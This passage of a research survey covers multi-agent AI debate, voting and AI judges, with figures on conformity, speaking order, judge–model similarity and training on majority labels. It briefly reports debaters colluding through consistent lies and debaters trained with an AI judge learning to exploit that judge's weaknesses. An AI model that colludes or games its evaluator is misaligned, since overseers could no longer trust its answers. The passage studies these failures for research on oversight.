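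| Accuracy after one exchange | Vote on the last answers | Score all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Prompt against conformity | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Scoring added about 7 to 9 points, and the prompt telling agents to resist their peers added about 2 to 3. But on questions of logic and specialist knowledge, scoring worked better with the ordinary prompt. Cui and colleagues suggest that agents without the relevant knowledge switched answers more or less at random when told to resist.

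Most of the panels had four agents, so a vote could tie two to two, in which case the program picked an answer arbitrarily. Some of the gain from scoring may come from settling such ties better. Scoring was also compared with a vote on the last answers, so the result does not show whether scoring would beat a vote on the first answers, before any discussion.

### Hiding who wrote what

A program can also keep an agent from discarding its first answer merely because another agent disagrees. Debate prompts normally label each response as the agent's own or another agent's. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), who also wrote *Debate or Vote*, removed these labels in *When Identity Skews Debate*. The Delphi method also hides authorship, but its members still know which judgement is their own.

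They looked at cases in which an agent and the one peer it could see had given different answers. Conformity, in their definition, is the share of these cases in which the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. They extended their earlier counting model so that an agent can give its own response a different weight from a peer's:

conformity − obstinacy = [(count for the peer's answer − count for its own) + (weight of the peer − weight of itself)] / new total of all counts

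Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for its own answer and 2 for the peer's. If both responses have a weight of 1, the counts become 4 and 3, and the agent has a 57% chance of keeping its own answer. If the peer's response has a weight of 4 instead, the counts become 4 and 6, and the agent has a 60% chance of adopting the peer's answer, although it initially favoured its own.

Without labels, an agent has no stated reason to weight the two responses differently, so the model predicts an average gap of zero between conformity and obstinacy for identical agents. When Choi and colleagues removed the labels, the gap for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The gap for Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.151 to −0.157, so its agents now favoured their own answers about as much as they had favoured their peers' before. On two other question sets, Llama's gap fell close to zero.

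*Who Convinced Whom?* found that labels had the opposite effect. When the experimenters labelled a peer's response as the agent's own, without changing its text, the odds of the agent choosing that response's answer roughly doubled for Qwen and tripled for Llama. Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B, but their prompts and questions differed, and one counted agents' answers after reasoning while the other measured the model's preference before it wrote anything. Labels clearly mattered in both, but a designer can't assume that they always make agents favour the peer's answer.

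In *Who Convinced Whom?*, an agent's choice depended more on whether it was told that a peer had a strong or poor track record on similar questions than on whether it was told that the peer was a professor or an ordinary member of the public. Hiding all such information would prevent an agent from giving undue weight to a peer's title, but it would also remove a true record of reliability.

Removing labels does not in itself make a panel more accurate. An agent without the bias that labels cause can still adopt a wrong answer if the argument for it is persuasive, and it can still see how many responses support each answer. If two of three copies of a model make the same mistake, the third still sees two responses supporting it.

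## When agreement stands in for an answer key

Most experiments on AI discussion use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell when a panel is unanimously wrong. Someone who asks AI systems to check a long proof or a research plan may have no answer key. They may treat agreement among the systems as evidence, or even train other systems on the agreed answers. Shared errors are most harmful when there is no answer key, because nothing outside the panel reveals them.

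### Debate before a judge

Oversight debate is meant for such questions, but it does not rely on agreement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a game in which two AI debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

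In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because Alice had a reason to mention it.

In the original debate game, the debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, while many later experiments assign them opposite sides. Both versions depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. Condorcet's theorem requires voters to err independently, but neither version of debate requires this of the debaters, because the judge does not count their answers as votes.

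"AI safety via debate" reports a simple experiment in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the classifier always received some reliable evidence.

A debater can refute only the errors it recognises. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters to keep them equally strong, but two copies of a network also share its false beliefs. Assigning opposite sides ensures that one debater argues for the right answer, but that debater may lack the facts to support it.

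Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. They warned that the debaters could then collude by telling lies that fit together. The judge would see two consistent accounts and have no opponent to point out the lies.

### Why debaters often open at the same time

Speaking order can also give one debater an advantage. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could speak simultaneously, hold a second debate in reverse order, or give the disadvantaged side extra points, as in the board game Go.

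*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous and sequential debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. Four models debated in pairs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater spoke three times. In the sequential version, the second debater could answer the first one's latest argument immediately and had the last word.

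Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, so without an order effect the second speaker should have won about 145. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than that.

Speaking order may not explain all of this advantage. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge that the researchers had written to conflict with its own views. Models often switched sides to suit this description, leaving the second speaker with the side the first had originally preferred. But the actual judge did not have the personality described and was told to be objective. Carro and colleagues also found that models argue more persuasively for views they hold, so the second speaker may often have had the easier side.

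When debaters make their statements simultaneously, neither can reply to the other within the same round, but the judge still has to read one argument first. Carro and colleagues therefore had the judge assess each simultaneous debate in both orders.

Neither precaution removes the influence of the judge's own opinions. On a typical question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates, regardless of which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues attribute much of this to the judge's prior beliefs, although one side may also have had better arguments.

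### Judges that make the same mistakes

If the judge is also a language model, it may share a false belief with both debaters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity between models called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

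Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. Chance agreement is the figure expected from two independent models with the same accuracy, whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. For four-option questions, this is

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / 3

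where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and give their chosen option a probability of 100%. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%.

| How the models fail | Observed agreement | CAPA |
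|---|---|---|
| Independently, with evenly spread errors | 65.3% | 0 |
| On the same questions no more than by chance, but always with the same wrong option | 68.0% | 0.08 |
| On the same questions, with evenly spread errors | 86.7% | 0.62 |
| On the same questions, always with the same wrong option | 100% | 1 |

CAPA counts both failing on the same questions and choosing the same wrong answers. A tempting wrong option can raise the score, as it does with simpler measures.

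The table also shows what can go wrong when a judge has no answer key. Suppose one of the two models is the judge and accepts any answer that matches its own. Its acceptance rate would then measure only how often the two models agree. It would accept 65.3% of the other model's answers in the first row and 100% in the last, although that model is right 80% of the time in both.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked each answer right or wrong using only their own knowledge. The researchers calculated similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on the multiple-choice versions (41% against 51%).

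Judges tended to accept more answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 across all the judges. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. So excluding a judge's own answers, or those of its model family, is not enough to make its scores neutral.

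Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the rates of matching errors. A preliminary check suggested that harder questions explained little of the trend. The study only covers models from early 2025 or before, so it does not show whether the trend has continued.

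### When a critic helps a weaker judge

A judge may do better if another model points out possible mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic read the solution and stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

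The comparison was consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
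| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first gain is sensitive to the prompt, and fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges usually checked the critic's claims for themselves. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge alone, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, 67% to 82% involved real checking when there was no critic, compared with 16% to 31% when there was one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general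 rule. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a better critic from the effect of the judge's checking, because the two always occurred together.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. The critic's task is to examine a solution it has already read, so its opening is not an independent first answer.

Shared blind spots could still limit this method. The same model played proposer and critic, and the judge always came from the same developer. When critics were wrong, they mostly approved bad solutions instead of inventing faults in good ones. A critic that shared the proposer's mistake would be expected to err this way, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

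### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements and spoke simultaneously for three rounds. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the general topic.

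| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The accuracy of people who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

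The comparison between people and AI models is also uneven. Most of the AI judges already had the right answer before the debate, and a judge that starts at 90% can rise only 10 points but can fall much further. The study shows that debate can mislead some AI judges, but it doesn't show that people would benefit more than AI judges if both began with the same knowledge.

Voting after the debate helped the human judges further. The majority vote of separate human verdicts was 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. When groups discussed the debate after reading it, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

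Prompts created the initial disagreement in the AI panels by giving some judges a correct general belief and others a false one, in nearly equal numbers, so the design built in an accuracy of around 50%. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The copies gave way to the majority more often when the majority was wrong. In three-judge panels that did not have to reach consensus, judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it in 25.8% of cases, compared with 17.7% for judges who alone held the wrong answer.

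Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on a mixed panel of seven judges drawn from five models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on a panel of seven copies of Claude. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the models alone may not account for the difference.

### Debate among seven AI judges

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a debate protocol for panels of AI judges. In the experiments, seven copies of one model first gave separate verdicts on a task, such as deciding which of two responses follows an instruction better. If they all agreed, the program returned that verdict at once. Otherwise, they read one another's answers and judged again, for up to ten rounds, after which the majority decided.

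Debate was more accurate than a vote in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, tied in one and was less accurate in six. Most differences were smaller than the stated margins of error. Of the five that were larger, two were gains and three were losses:

| Model and test | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar (following instructions) | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLMBar | 66.2% | 69.8% |
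| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BIG-Bench (reasoning) | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Hu and colleagues' theorem on when debate beats a vote requires at least one first response to reflect the right idea about the task. It also assumes that responses are independent once the idea behind them is fixed. The first condition fails when all the judges share the same misunderstanding, so the theorem does not apply in the most dangerous case.

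To save computation, the researchers added a second stopping rule. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each question and fit a statistical curve to these counts. If the curve barely changes for two rounds in a row, the debate stops. Debates usually stopped after four to seven rounds, and accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than with all ten.

The rule counts correct verdicts, so it needs an answer key. A designer could use questions with known answers to choose a fixed number of rounds, but could not apply the rule directly to a question whose answer nobody can check.

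Stopping a debate when the judges agree doesn't require an answer key, but the judges may agree on a wrong answer. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, most panels had either seven correct judges or none by the second round of debate.

### When the majority answer becomes the training label

A wrong verdict affects one decision, but a wrong training label can affect every later answer to similar questions. If developers use majority answers as labels, training can reinforce a shared error as follows:

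1. **Sampling.** A model answers a question many times, without seeing its other answers.
2. **Labelling.** A program treats the most common answer as correct.
3. **Reward.** Training makes the model more likely to give that answer.
4. **Repetition.** The next set of answers agrees more closely, so the same label wins by a larger margin.

The earlier model is right on 90% of easy questions and 23.3% of hard ones, so the majority answer in a large enough sample gives the right label for easy questions and the wrong one for hard questions. The table shows the results for different mixes of easy and hard questions in a set of 100, assuming training continues until the model always gives the majority answer.

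| Easy and hard questions | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Answers matching the majority before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 76.7% | 80% | 87.3% | 100% |
| 70 and 30 | 70.0% | 70% | 86.0% | 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 63.3% | 60% | 84.7% | 100% |

The same method improves the first model, leaves the second equally accurate and makes the third worse. A developer without an answer key sees only the last two columns, which look like success in every case. Hiding the answers from one another in step 1 does not prevent this. (The calculation assumes that training on one question does not improve answers to others. Real training might do so, in which case some wrong majorities could change.)

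False approval is especially harmful here. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. In their three successful pairings, adding a critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. They tested the labels but did not train a model on them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes two 2026 experiments that did train models through debate. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to provide the rewards. Accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback.

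Goel and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns from another model's imperfect labels. They fine-tuned small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 15 language tasks and used their answers to train larger models of 7 to 9 billion. Each training run used labels from one small model, not from a majority vote.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
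| Small supervisor | 79.2% |
| Larger model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The larger models became more accurate than their supervisors, so training on faulty labels does not always reproduce the faults. They gained more on tasks where they had initially been less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the larger model and its supervisor.

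The larger model could sometimes overcome a wrong label because it had knowledge of its own. The supervisor got some test questions wrong that a larger model trained on correct labels got right. On those questions, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. When a model learns from its own majority answers, the labels come from the same knowledge that produced the errors, so they are less likely to supply the knowledge it lacks.
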